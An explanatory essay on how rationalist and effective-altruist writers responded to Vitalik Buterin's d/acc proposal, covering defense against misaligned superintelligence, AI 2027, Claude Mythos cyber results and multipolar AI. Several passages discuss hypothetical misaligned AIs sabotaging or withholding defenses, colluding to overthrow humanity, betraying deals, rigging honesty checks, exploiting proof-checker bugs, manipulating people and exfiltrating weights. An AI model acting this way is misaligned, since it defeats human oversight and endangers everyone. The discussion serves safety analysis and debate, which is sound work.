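# Rationalist and effective altruist responses to d/acc and crypto-based AI safety

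## What Buterin proposed and who answered

d/acc is a program for steering technology. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed it in November 2023. He wants people to speed up the technologies that help them protect themselves, so long as the protection does not require handing more power to a central authority. The program covers disease, war, computer security and public argument as well as artificial intelligence. AI is where it met the rationalists and the effective altruists, two overlapping communities that had worried about the subject for years before most people had heard of it.

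Rationalists are people who try to reason better about evidence, probability and their own biases. They gathered around LessWrong, a forum the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time, and their main online meeting place is the EA Forum. Both groups include people who want AI development stopped and people who think stopping it would be a disaster, so any claim about what LessWrong as a whole thinks is probably wrong.

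Many of them do share a fear of misaligned superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task, and a misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would not endorse. Such a system could threaten humans without hating them. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) gives the standard argument, known as instrumental convergence. Whatever its goal, a very capable system will usually achieve more of it by acquiring resources and protecting itself from interference. The Earth holds the resources, and humans are the most likely source of interference. Nobody knows how to give the system a goal of protecting humans that would hold up in situations its designers never thought of.

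Buterin calls this risk speculative but takes it seriously. In 2024 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that grew out of effective altruism, that he put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at 8 or 9 percent, down from 10. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put it at around 10 percent. Their disagreements are about how to respond to a risk of that size.

### The 2023 essay

Buterin was replying to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose "techno-optimist manifesto" of October 2023 praised technology and markets and treated caution as an ideology of stagnation. At the same time, a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was gaining followers. It held that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible. Buterin agrees with much of what Andreessen and e/acc say. Life expectancy has kept rising over the past century despite dips during the two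 world wars, and he thinks even a decade's delay to progress does enormous harm.

Buterin disagrees that the drive to "maximize profit" is enough to steer technology in a good direction. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became good because decades of worry about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them. He reads this history as showing that people fix the problems technology causes, but only when they decide to.

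Buterin sees AI as the major exception to the rule that pessimists about technology turn out wrong. He compares it to much rarer events, such as humans surpassing monkeys, rather than to the printing press and the telephone, as people who call it just another technology do. He thinks a superintelligence that turned on humanity might leave no survivors, but does not believe this of climate change, an artificial pandemic or nuclear war.

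Buterin is not keen on friendly superintelligence either. When he asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligence that they would want to live in, by far the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels, where humans live long, comfortable lives and artificial Minds run everything. He sees those humans as pets. He also fears that a tyranny equipped with automated surveillance and robot armies might never fall. Rulers have always depended on officials and soldiers, who can be slow, far away or unwilling to shoot, and these technologies would end that dependence.

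That last fear sets him apart from much of the AI safety world. He complains that too many plans to save the world involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. His alternative is d/acc, in which the "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. "Differential" comes from effective altruists, who had for years discussed differential technology development, the idea that protective inventions should arrive before the dangerous ones they guard against. Buterin tells effective altruists that d/acc is a rebranding of that idea, with more weight on liberal and democratic values.

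Buterin ties defense to democracy through the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. When attacking is easy, people need a strong protector, who ends up in charge, but small, free communities can survive without one when defending is easy. His main example is mountainous Switzerland, with the Eurasian steppe as the opposite case. These examples illustrate the argument but don't test it, and some cases don't fit. Castles, for instance, favored the defender but gave Europe feudal lords, an exception Buterin himself named a little over a year later. It suggests that good defenses do not produce free societies by themselves, and that "decentralized" has to be a separate requirement.

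On superintelligence he was much less sure of himself. A single international consortium that built it would, he thought, be on its way to becoming a world government. He ran nine small polls on social media, asking whether people would prefer one body to monopolize advanced AI or everyone to wait ten years. A majority chose the delay in all nine, and by at least two to one in seven. The people who answer Buterin's polls are hardly a sample of the public, but one might have expected that crowd to be the most hostile to delay. He even wondered whether a ban on extremely advanced AI research might prove more popular than licensing, if governments also required open source for the models that stayed legal. (In AI the usual arrangement of this sort is open weights: a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, so that anyone can run or modify it.)

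Opponents of a single project generally want what Buterin calls polytheistic AI, in which many AIs of similar strength keep each other in check. Writers on these forums call such a world multipolar. Buterin liked the idea but doubted that it would last. Ethereum's community had to work to cut the share of its dominant client software from above 70 percent to under 45. He saw no one who could restore the balance among AIs once they had surpassed humans. He hoped people would merge with the machines, starting with AI tools that keep a person involved at every step, then brain-computer interfaces, and perhaps eventually uploaded minds. Wiblin said in his introduction to the interview that he suspected this was a vain hope.

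### Four kinds of defense

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that d/acc includes four kinds of defense. Two concern the physical world and differ by the size of the threat. The other two concern information and differ by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is.

- **Large physical threats**, such as tanks and missiles. His favorite examples are not weapons. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains, so he would like every village to have its own solar power.
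- **Small physical threats**, chiefly disease. Filtering indoor air slows the spread of a new virus before anyone has identified it, and nobody has to order a lockdown.
- **Plainly hostile information**, such as hacking and fraud. A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of cryptography that lets someone prove one fact and reveal nothing else. A passport holder could prove to a website that she is a unique citizen of her country without showing which citizen, and the site could keep out fake accounts without collecting names.
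- **Disputed information**, where one side's misinformation is the other side's truth. Community Notes, the correction system on X, favors notes that users across the political spectrum approve of, so no official has to rule on what is true.

The case for d/acc is easiest to make for disease, because defenses such as air filters are hard to use as weapons, and hardest to make for military technology. Buterin argues that enthusiasm for American weapons as a force for good means betting that America will stay both dominant and good, and he is unwilling to make that bet.

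### The 2025 follow-up

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, clarified the idea by considering what happens when one part of it is dropped. Without the preference for defense, it becomes a decentralized e/acc, which might prevent a dictatorship for a while but would leave people exposed to attack until somebody set himself up as their permanent protector. Without decentralization, the central authority itself can be the danger, and he cites the risky virus research that several governments funded before Covid. Without acceleration, whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead.

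The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety people, who argued that fifty years would leave enough time to build filters and secure software. But if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years beyond that, they said, speeding up good technology will not be enough, and somebody has to slow the dangerous kind. Buterin had already called this a fair critique in the 80,000 Hours interview. He replied then that his own forecasts ranged from five years to five hundred, so work across the whole range made sense, and that people who want more time should know what they would use it for. By 2025 he admitted that his first essay had no strategy for slowing anything down "beyond vague appeals to not build risky forms of superintelligence".

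Buterin asked what regulation he would support if the risk were high and time were short. He began with legal liability. If users must pay for the harm their AI does, developers have a reason to sell tools that do only what the user wants. Some users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to developers and to companies that offer AI as a service. He also suggested holding the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks liable, which would give laboratories and data centers a motive to secure their machines. If liability proved too weak, he would turn to a mechanism for reducing the world's computing power for a year or two.

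Buterin had a low opinion of ordinary AI regulation. Rules that apply above a certain training cost go out of date quickly, and governments tend to exempt their own militaries, which he considered the most likely source of a disaster. He had limited faith in his own proposals too, and called them stopgaps because a laptop can probably do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. They are meant to give people time to build defenses. An AI that tried to seize the world might hack computers, release a plague or persuade people to submit. d/acc includes a kind of defense against each, though a superintelligence might find other routes.

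### Who answered, and how

In the first essay, Buterin thanks two people who disagree with him, Nate Soares and Jaan Tallinn, for their feedback. Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. Tallinn, who helped create Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology and has received a very large donation from Buterin.

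The early reception was warm. Fortune (2023) presented the essay as a response to Andreessen, yet Andreessen shared it approvingly. Wiblin noted with some amazement that an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes did too. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, admired how the essay combined ideas that people usually see as opposed. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, posted Buterin's essay there within days. He wrote that a lot of it resonated with him but that he had conflicting feelings about trying to create social movements and ideologies in this way.

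Wiblin liked the essay too, and his theory was that it succeeded because Buterin took the fear of Big Brother as seriously as the fear of rogue AI. He suspected that seemingly technical disputes, such as whether an AI would go rogue, often come down to how much people trust authority. Wiblin also suggested to Buterin that everyone liked the essay because it had not chosen a side. Buterin replied that policy has more than one dimension, and that he could do more good by telling people who want to build things what to build.

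Matt Clifford, a co-founder of the startup incubator Entrepreneur First who had helped lead Britain's AI Safety Summit, called defensive acceleration "one of the most important ideas in the world today". In 2024 the incubator opened def/acc, a program for defensive startups. It paid founders' living costs for twelve weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000, and 80,000 Hours advertised the program to its listeners.

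A more worried group finds d/acc useful but insufficient. Wei Dai, whose 1998 proposal for digital money anticipated Bitcoin, sympathized with Buterin's outlook but feared that AI may inherently work against defense, decentralization and democracy, and that efforts to counter this might not be enough. Another reader of Habryka's post pointed out that the new label excluded people who think some technologies also need slowing down. In 2025, Buterin moved partway toward this group's view, at least for the case in which superintelligence is close.

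Some writers on these sites strongly advocate slowing or stopping AI development, independently of d/acc. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the harm from regulating AI too much is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She also doubts that a pause would last forever, since people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, advises anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone to stop, and ideally to tell the others to stop too. Buterin's reservation, as he explained it to Wiblin, is that an authority strong enough to enforce a pause on superintelligence could later restrict other technologies, and that many factions would fight to control it.

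Others on LessWrong oppose any pause. The contributor wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that investment drives much of the current progress, that a pause would scare investors away, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

Soares is among those who think defense fails against a superintelligence. He and Yudkowsky published a book in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean the title literally. They argue that nobody can yet control what such a system would want and that humans would lose a contest with it, so the only protection is an international agreement not to build one. On that view, better vaccines and safer software are worth having but don't solve this problem. One reader of the 2023 essay made a related objection to its history, that smog and acid rain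 gave people years to react, while people might not get a second try with a superintelligence. Buterin has since argued at length for the prospects of defense in a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario with a darker ending in which misaligned AI kills humanity.

Others would rather see careful companies stay ahead. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Nicholas Decker (2026) argues as an economist that monitoring and delay cost money, and that only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leaders paused, he argues, their rivals would catch up and everybody would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which makes the race look less frightening. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

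The best-known holder of this position is Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist behind the blog Astral Codex Ten, though it is his second choice. In a reply that Ben Pace (2026) quotes and argues against in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says he would most like everyone, including governments, to agree on a mutual pause. Failing that, he wants the most safety-minded companies to arrange a pause among themselves, which they can do only if they are in front. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, rejects this fallback as one more plan in which the good guys race ahead for everybody's benefit. They are closer on a mutual pause. Buterin wrote in 2025 that if someone has to be limited, it is better to limit everyone on an equal footing.

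## Can defense hold against a misaligned superintelligence?

d/acc helps against a misaligned superintelligence only if defense against one is possible. When Buterin's first essay reached LessWrong in 2023, two readers gave reasons to doubt it.

One reader warned that people might not get a second try with a superintelligence the way they did with smog. Buterin's optimism about technology rests on a pattern in which one version of technology causes a problem and the next version fixes it, and the pattern breaks if the first version wipes out humanity. So the history of environmental repair isn't much evidence about superintelligence. Defenders would have to prepare in advance for attacks that nobody has seen yet.

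Wei Dai's doubts about defense concern persuasion. An AI can learn to manipulate people by trial and error because it is easy to measure whether the target did what the manipulator wanted. Training an AI to protect people from manipulation is harder because somebody first has to specify how manipulation differs from a good argument that changes someone's mind, and no simple measurement captures that difference. Dai suspects that the same difficulty will slow philosophy relative to science, where researchers can check an AI's answers against the facts and train it on the results.

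Another reader suggested that each extra unit of computing power may add less and less to what an AI can do in the real world. If so, an escaped superintelligence would be more capable than the AIs that humans still controlled, but not overwhelmingly so, and humans who held most of the computers and weapons could still win.

A made-up example shows when this works. Suppose the attacker has a million units of computing power and the defender has ten million. If usefulness grows in proportion to computing power, the defender leads by ten to one. If it grows with the logarithm (base 10), the defender leads by only 7 to 6. Diminishing returns therefore hurt the defender when both sides run equally good AI, but they help when the attacker's AI is better. Suppose the attacker gets a hundred times as much out of each unit. The attacker then leads by ten to one with proportional growth, but by only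 8 to 7 with logarithmic growth, a gap the defender might close with more weapons and factories.

Even a small lead can be decisive, though. A chess program's rating rises roughly with the logarithm of its thinking time, yet a player rated 400 points higher can still expect to score about 91 percent. The reader believed that current algorithms show diminishing returns but admitted that a future algorithm might not.

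### Buterin's answer to AI 2027

Buterin made his fullest case for defense in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese rival, DeepCent, and wrongly believes it has aligned its AI. A system called Consensus-1 ends up in control of the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

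Buterin objects that in the scenario, the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same, even though cancer and aging are cured by 2029. If technology advances that fast, he argues, defenders should get some of it too. He leaves aside whether the scenario's dates are plausible and whether superintelligence is dangerous by default.

Buterin starts with the plague. Cleaner air might cut the transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of four, instant tests that let infected people isolate by another factor of three, and a crude boost to the immune system by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, within his range of 10 to 20. He writes that this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles, but that holds only near the top of his range. By the usual estimate, a person with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune,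 so a tenfold cut would still let it spread. He does think much larger cuts are possible.

Sensors that read unfamiliar genetic sequences could also catch a weapon that spreads without symptoms, unlike PCR tests, which only find known sequences. Under the scenario's assumptions, he would expect people in 2030 to wear devices that print and inject treatments on the spot. He admits that these defenses don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), but he doubts that either could bring such a sudden and complete victory. He doesn't expect humans to come through a biological war unharmed, but he hopes that an AI in a powerful position would not risk an attack that had a good chance of partly failing.

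These defenses work only under three conditions:

1. Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 doesn't control them all.
2. Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's or city's defenses at once.
3. Consensus-1 doesn't control public information so completely that nobody wants to build defenses.

Buterin thinks local control is possible but not certain, depending on whether governments choose local and open-source systems or all rely on one contractor. Pessimists tend to treat defense against hacking and persuasion as hopeless, so he discusses those at more length.

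Buterin expects defenders to win against hackers in the long run. If only the attacker has a superhuman bug-finder, the attacker will find plenty of bugs, but if everyone has one, developers will run it before they release their code and little will be left to find. He expects bugs to survive in unimportant software, and in programs whose makers can't specify exactly what they want, but not in the systems that keep people alive. He knows that most security experts are more pessimistic. Part of his case rests on a trend in bug rates from an AI-written survey, which is weak evidence. His better argument is that if a hundred million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed can't produce secure code, then superintelligence is much weaker than the people predicting it believe.

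To defend against AI persuasion, he wants people to have a loyal AI running on their own devices, so that nobody faces a superhuman persuader without help from a nearly superhuman analyst. A Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumors is a modest start. Most people won't have anything better within a few years, so he would settle at first for protecting politicians, civil servants and programmers at important companies. Dai's objection applies here, because it is easy to score an AI on whether it spots a fraudulent link but much harder to score it on whether it can tell which of two clever arguments is manipulating a minister.

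Buterin still wants to slow superintelligence down, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware that doesn't exempt the military, and he still supports alignment research. But he thinks defense becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead, so well-meaning people who join a leading company to help it win may be making things worse.

### Who would build the defenses?

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author and a former OpenAI employee, copied the essay to LessWrong and answered it passage by passage in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He agreed with much of it, including that longer timelines leave more room for defense, that a single AI hegemon is a worrying goal, and that real events would probably be messier than his scenario. He wants countries to govern AI development together, and thinks this could work even if attackers generally have the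 advantage.

His main objection is about who would make the wearable devices. He imagines that by 2028, OpenBrain and DeepCent have bought, partnered with or crushed their competitors, and their misaligned AIs produce nearly all new technology. Those AIs would cure cancer, but they would sabotage anything that could stop them. This also answers the dilemma about secure code, which shows that a superintelligence could write such code but not that it would.

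Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made the same point in the comments on Kokotajlo's post and added that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any we can list, so rebutting plague, hacking and persuasion one at a time doesn't help much. Another commenter, Viliam, suggested that the AI might invent an unusual virus and then sell filters that stop every virus except that one. Awkwardly, no evidence about a particular defense could ever count against Demski's argument, but it is still a good reason not to conclude from three rebuttals that we would be safe.

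Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, thought the AIs would find it harder to withhold defenses without getting caught. OpenBrain's employees, who don't want to die, could ask an early model for the fifty most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for another fifty. If the experts have a great idea that the model missed, that is some evidence of misalignment, and the company can train against it.

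Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could list the ten best ways to stop OpenAI from gathering unaccountable power, and that OpenAI is quite possibly doing none of them, but that nobody can turn this into a consensus that the company is evil. An AI could likewise run many showy defensive projects and neglect the ones that matter. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, objected that a whole company pressing its own AI is more like the government and civil society together pressing OpenAI, which would have an effect. Kokotajlo conceded this for a company that distrusts its AI, but said that the leadership in his scenario trusts it. Davidson doubted that a real company would make the effort. By the end, they disagreed more about whether anyone would be suspicious enough to run the check than about whether it could work.

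They also disagreed about how much a head start matters. Kokotajlo accepts that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could foil any particular attack, but he fears that the rival would still lose if it were six months behind, because the stronger AI might think of something the weaker one had missed. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the frontier, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would alone take longer than that.

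Davidson answered that a delay of six months seems fine because physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. This is convincing if the attacker needs robot factories, but less convincing if the attacker uses a virus, which an AI could probably make long before the world's buildings had filters. Slow construction hurts the side with more to build, which against disease is the defender, so it is also a good reason to start on the filters now.

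Surviving the first strike might not be enough. Kokotajlo grants that Buterin's measures could prevent a knockout blow, but argues that even if France's power grid withstands superintelligent hackers, France still has to beat an army of robots from the world's two largest economies. Finnveden points out that Buterin's condition about local control should cover this, since perhaps no single AI would command even the American military. Kokotajlo thinks America could arrange its forces that way but won't, because it would lose time against China and its leaders would already have decided that OpenBrain's AI was safe. If he is right, the deterrence Buterin hopes for is also less likely to work, because an AI that expects to win a long war has less to lose from a failed first strike.

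Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over whatever machinery people built for the hunt. This was perhaps the only one of his policy conclusions that Kokotajlo rejected. Kokotajlo prefers armor where it is available, but argues that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't keep everyone in body armor. He thinks superintelligence is similar: the world might survive some misaligned weaker AIs, but the most powerful ones have to be aligned.

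Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read the essay, asked where the AI is that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody built it before such cases appeared, if defensive AI is going to stay ahead of harmful AI. He added that even after Covid, governments didn't shut down the laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous. His examples are about whether people act on a threat, while Buterin mostly writes about which defenses are possible. Both may be right, in which case people could have the means to protect themselves and still fail to use them.

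Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario of three to five pages. It would describe the defensive work that people could start today, the point where events depart from *AI 2027*, and how misaligned AIs then fail to take over by 2035 despite having won the trust of political and corporate leaders. He predicted that anyone writing it would get stuck on who builds the defenses, and when. He later asked Davidson for one too. Three months later, nobody had posted one in the thread. Such a scenario would be valuable because Buterin answers each threat separately, while much of the disagreement is about the order of events.

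### Evidence from computer security in 2026

AI is already changing both attack and defense in computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and distinguished between finding a flaw and building an attack that exploits it. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models are about four months of progress apart, so leads almost as long as the one that frightens Kokotajlo already occur, at least in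 one skill. Anthropic used its lead to help defenders first, which is a partial answer to Yudkowsky.

The improvement in finding flaws is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organizations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for that money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This result is consistent with Buterin's claim about code whose defenders have had good tools for a while, but most code has had far less attention. Epoch AI expects that wide access to such models would force people to patch much faster.

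Tests of whole attacks were also inconclusive. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. But Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought AI had crossed a threshold where its hacking abilities become quite scary. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, was "50/50" on the answer.

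In July the same model found a weakness in HAWK that better programming could not have fixed. HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, designed to resist quantum computers, and was fairly far along in the American process for choosing standards. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the model developed and verified its attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000. The researcher who gave it occasional guidance did not specialize in this kind of cryptography.

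In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) explains that the attack roughly halves HAWK's bits of security. Breaking a scheme with n bits of security takes about 2ⁿ steps, so a drop from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make the scheme 18 billion billion times easier to break. Larger keys could restore the margin, but HAWK's whole appeal was its efficiency. Its designers withdrew it, according to the French article *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse*. Green found it especially concerning that the attack extended tools experts already knew well and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

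Nobody had deployed HAWK, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) confirms that the attack affects no production systems. Defenders therefore found the flaw in time. An attacker who had found it first could have kept it secret and waited for people to start using the scheme.

The best news for Buterin came in October, when Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Ordinary testing checks only the inputs it tries, whereas a proof covers every input within its stated limits. According to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these proofs are limited to 239 entry points that programmers use for testing,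 to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a model of a Linux system on a RISC-V processor.

The earlier work was limited to RISC-V chips, which are much less common than x86 ones. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux. The security firms behind the proof combined frontier AI with expert guidance.

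Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes specifying what the program should do and modeling the world it runs in. If the specification leaves out something important, the program can satisfy it and still be dangerous. Buterin had expected some bugs to survive for this reason.

These examples don't settle the case of superintelligence, because in each one the AI did the defensive work that people asked of it. Kokotajlo and Demski worry about an AI that decides for itself which defenses to build well. Software also favors the defender more than most fields do. A simple program can check a proof, so people can use proofs even from an AI they don't trust, but no such program can check a vaccine or political advice. A superintelligence might also get around the proofs. Thane Ruthenis argued in the 2025 thread that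 it would exploit bugs in the proof checker or human misunderstandings of what the proof covers. Such misunderstandings can occur even without a superintelligence, given what Tolmach and Klaus write about specifications.

### Reserving AI labor for defense

If AI can do this much defensive work, someone has to decide how much of the AI's time should go to that work. Under a proposal on the EA Forum, AI developers would pledge a substantial share of their "cognitive assets" (the amount and quality of AI thinking available to them) to alignment research, governance, and better computer security and protection against disease. A company could write the pledge into its charter or give that share to an organization that cares about safety.

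The pledge's timing is attractive because companies would get the work out of their AIs while people can still check the results, before the problem of withheld defenses becomes serious. But a company can't sell the AI labor it uses for defense to customers, or use it to build a better model. Each company might be willing to make the pledge if its rivals did, but afraid to go first.

The author suggests that the companies agree on shared principles through an industry body, and notes that some have made commitments alone. Project Glasswing is an example of a company paying for defense without waiting for its rivals. The author's own example was OpenAI's promise to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, less than a year after the promise.

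## Does spreading AI widely make it safer?

OpenAI could disband its alignment team because nobody outside the company had the power to stop it. Buterin doesn't want the world's safety to depend on one developer in this way, however good its intentions. In his reply to *AI 2027*, he worried about the common assumption that the only way forward is to build one dominant AI, align it and help it win the race.

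Part of his case is political, since whoever controlled such an AI could rule everyone else. He also argued that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters by then. That defense works only if a second-strongest AI exists and someone independent controls it. Tom Davidson similarly wrote in the comments on Kokotajlo's post that if defense works, people should be much happier about a world where one laboratory solves alignment and the others fail, and that they have a reason to oppose merging the laboratories into a single project.

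A merger also has an advantage, because a project without rivals can go slowly. In the happier ending of *AI 2027*, the American projects merge. Critics of dispersal also point out that it lets more people misuse AI, and that it might just replace one misaligned AI with several.

### Misuse

Publishing a model's weights is the most thorough way to spread it. Nobody can recall the copies, and anyone with some skill can train the safeguards out of them. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post, yonathan_arbel, wrote that enthusiasts already produce "uncensored" versions of many open models. He also thought the next big advance might be a clever idea that needs little computing power and can run on a small cloud. If so, keeping today's best models closed would not contain the danger for long.

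Suppose a million people download a model, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting a mass attack in a given year. The chance that at least one of them tries is about 63 percent. If defenses stop 99 attempts out of 100, the chance that an attack succeeds falls to about 1 percent a year, but that still adds up to about 39 percent over fifty years. Wide access to a dangerous ability is therefore tolerable only where defenses are already very good, so it is crucial that defenders get the ability before attackers do. Anthropic could give Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first because it had not released the weights, whereas an open release would have reached attackers on the same day.

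### Would many AIs keep each other in check?

Having several AIs protects people from misalignment only if they don't all fail together. If five leading AIs each have a 50 percent chance of being misaligned, and those chances are independent, the chance that all five are misaligned is about 3 percent. If one shared flaw in training causes every failure, that chance is 50 percent, the same as with a single AI.

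Abram Demski expects something closer to the second case. He argued that Buterin's picture requires a much more multipolar future than *AI 2027* projects, and that even hundreds or thousands of top companies might not provide it, because they would all use similar methods and data. One model's output already ends up in the training data of others and can make them behave like it. Kokotajlo had a related objection to Buterin's hope that everyone will own a loyal AI. In *AI 2027*'s darker ending, humanity never learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there are no loyal AIs to distribute.

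Lukas Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate. If no aligned superintelligence existed, they would have the motive and the ability to overthrow humanity and divide the gains among themselves. He thought the American government might well buy military AI from several companies, but this would not help if every company's AI was misaligned.

A commenter called GideonF disagreed, arguing that if three misaligned AIs could take over and split the future's resources equally, one of them might do better by helping humanity defeat the other two in return for, say, 80 percent. Thane Ruthenis replied that humans can't make a genuine deal with a superintelligence, because they can neither enforce it nor check that the AI means to comply. Ruthenis argued that the AI would betray them once they stopped being useful, and that any tool it gave them to check its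 honesty would be rigged.

Davidson asked why AIs would find it easier to trust each other than to trust humans. An AI that plans to break the law and lie its way into power is a poor partner, and its fellow conspirators can't take it to court. Revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win for much the same reason. Humans can offer an agreement under laws they intend to keep in force. Only one AI would need to accept and expose the rest, and the agreement might not cost humans much if each extra bit of wealth benefits the AI less than the last.

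Finnveden favored offering deals but did not think they would reliably prevent a takeover. The AIs could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after a takeover, so they would not have to rely on promises. Humans might also be unable to tell which AI's accusations were true. Even if a generous enough offer would avert disaster, he put the chance of humans making it below 50 percent. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually get good at making useful deals and that humans might well not, but pointed out that a few people could make an offer without waiting for everyone. Finnveden answered that a few people can't give an AI lasting legal rights unless a government is on board, though an AI with modest wants might settle for "a big bitcoin wallet".

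Ruthenis has the stronger argument if the AIs are already far beyond human understanding. Davidson's is stronger for the period before that, when courts still work and people can recognize plain evidence of a plot, such as an AI trying to copy its weights out of a data center. That is a reason to work out the offers early. Demski's worry also makes Finnveden's more serious, since AIs with similar training would presumably find it easier to predict and trust each other.

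### Can small groups keep up?

All these arguments depend on power being able to stay dispersed, and AI may make that harder. Wei Dai's doubts about decentralization seem to have rested partly on economies of scale. As a company grows, its employees pursue their own ends and its managers spend more effort checking on them, so beyond some size further growth isn't worthwhile. Copies of one AI could share the same goals and coordinate easily, so a company staffed by them might keep growing past the point where a human one would stop. Competition would then favor a few giants even if nobody wanted them. The copies would also share the same weaknesses. Ethereum's developers disliked depending on one dominant client for the same reason, but a giant company could probably afford to guard against that risk.

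One reader who replied to Buterin on LessWrong in March 2025 shared his preference for technology that small groups can use, but doubted that small groups could build much of it, since a large group can make anything a small one can and more. A village can use solar panels independently, for example, but only a large industry can manufacture them, so only their consumption is decentralized. The reader also wondered whether a culture of d/acc would last for generations if people's incentives favored something else.

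Open weights fit this description quite well. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserved the term "open source" for models whose developers also release the training data and code. His timeline of key open-weight models lists ten releases from January 2025 to August 2026, nine from Chinese companies and one, gpt-oss, from OpenAI. People who run these models depend on a handful of companies for the next version, but no foreign company can switch off the version they already have. They keep it, just as a village keeps its panels if the factory closes.

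### Regulation without a hegemon

Kokotajlo shares Buterin's worry about a single hegemon and agreed with him that an "open source bad" mentality becomes more risky. His agreement prompted yonathan_arbel's comment about uncensored models, but it does not make clear which models Kokotajlo would be content to see published.

Another commenter asked what the alternative to a hegemon could be if attackers generally beat defenders. Kokotajlo said he favors international regulation, which would be "one hegemon" only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, replied that two of the five countries with a permanent veto on the Council, America and China, are racing each other to build the technology. He thought agreements between middle powers such as Canada and the European Union were more likely.

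America and China could sign a treaty outside the Council, as countries did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the veto is probably not the main obstacle. But both would have to want one, and agreements between middle powers would not bind the countries where the leading companies are.

### Scott Alexander's Plan C

In autumn 2026 the argument turned to what safety-minded people should do while no such treaty exists. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, sorted the options into two broad plans. Plan A is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades, during which people would work on alignment, make humans more intelligent or find ways to extend the pause indefinitely.

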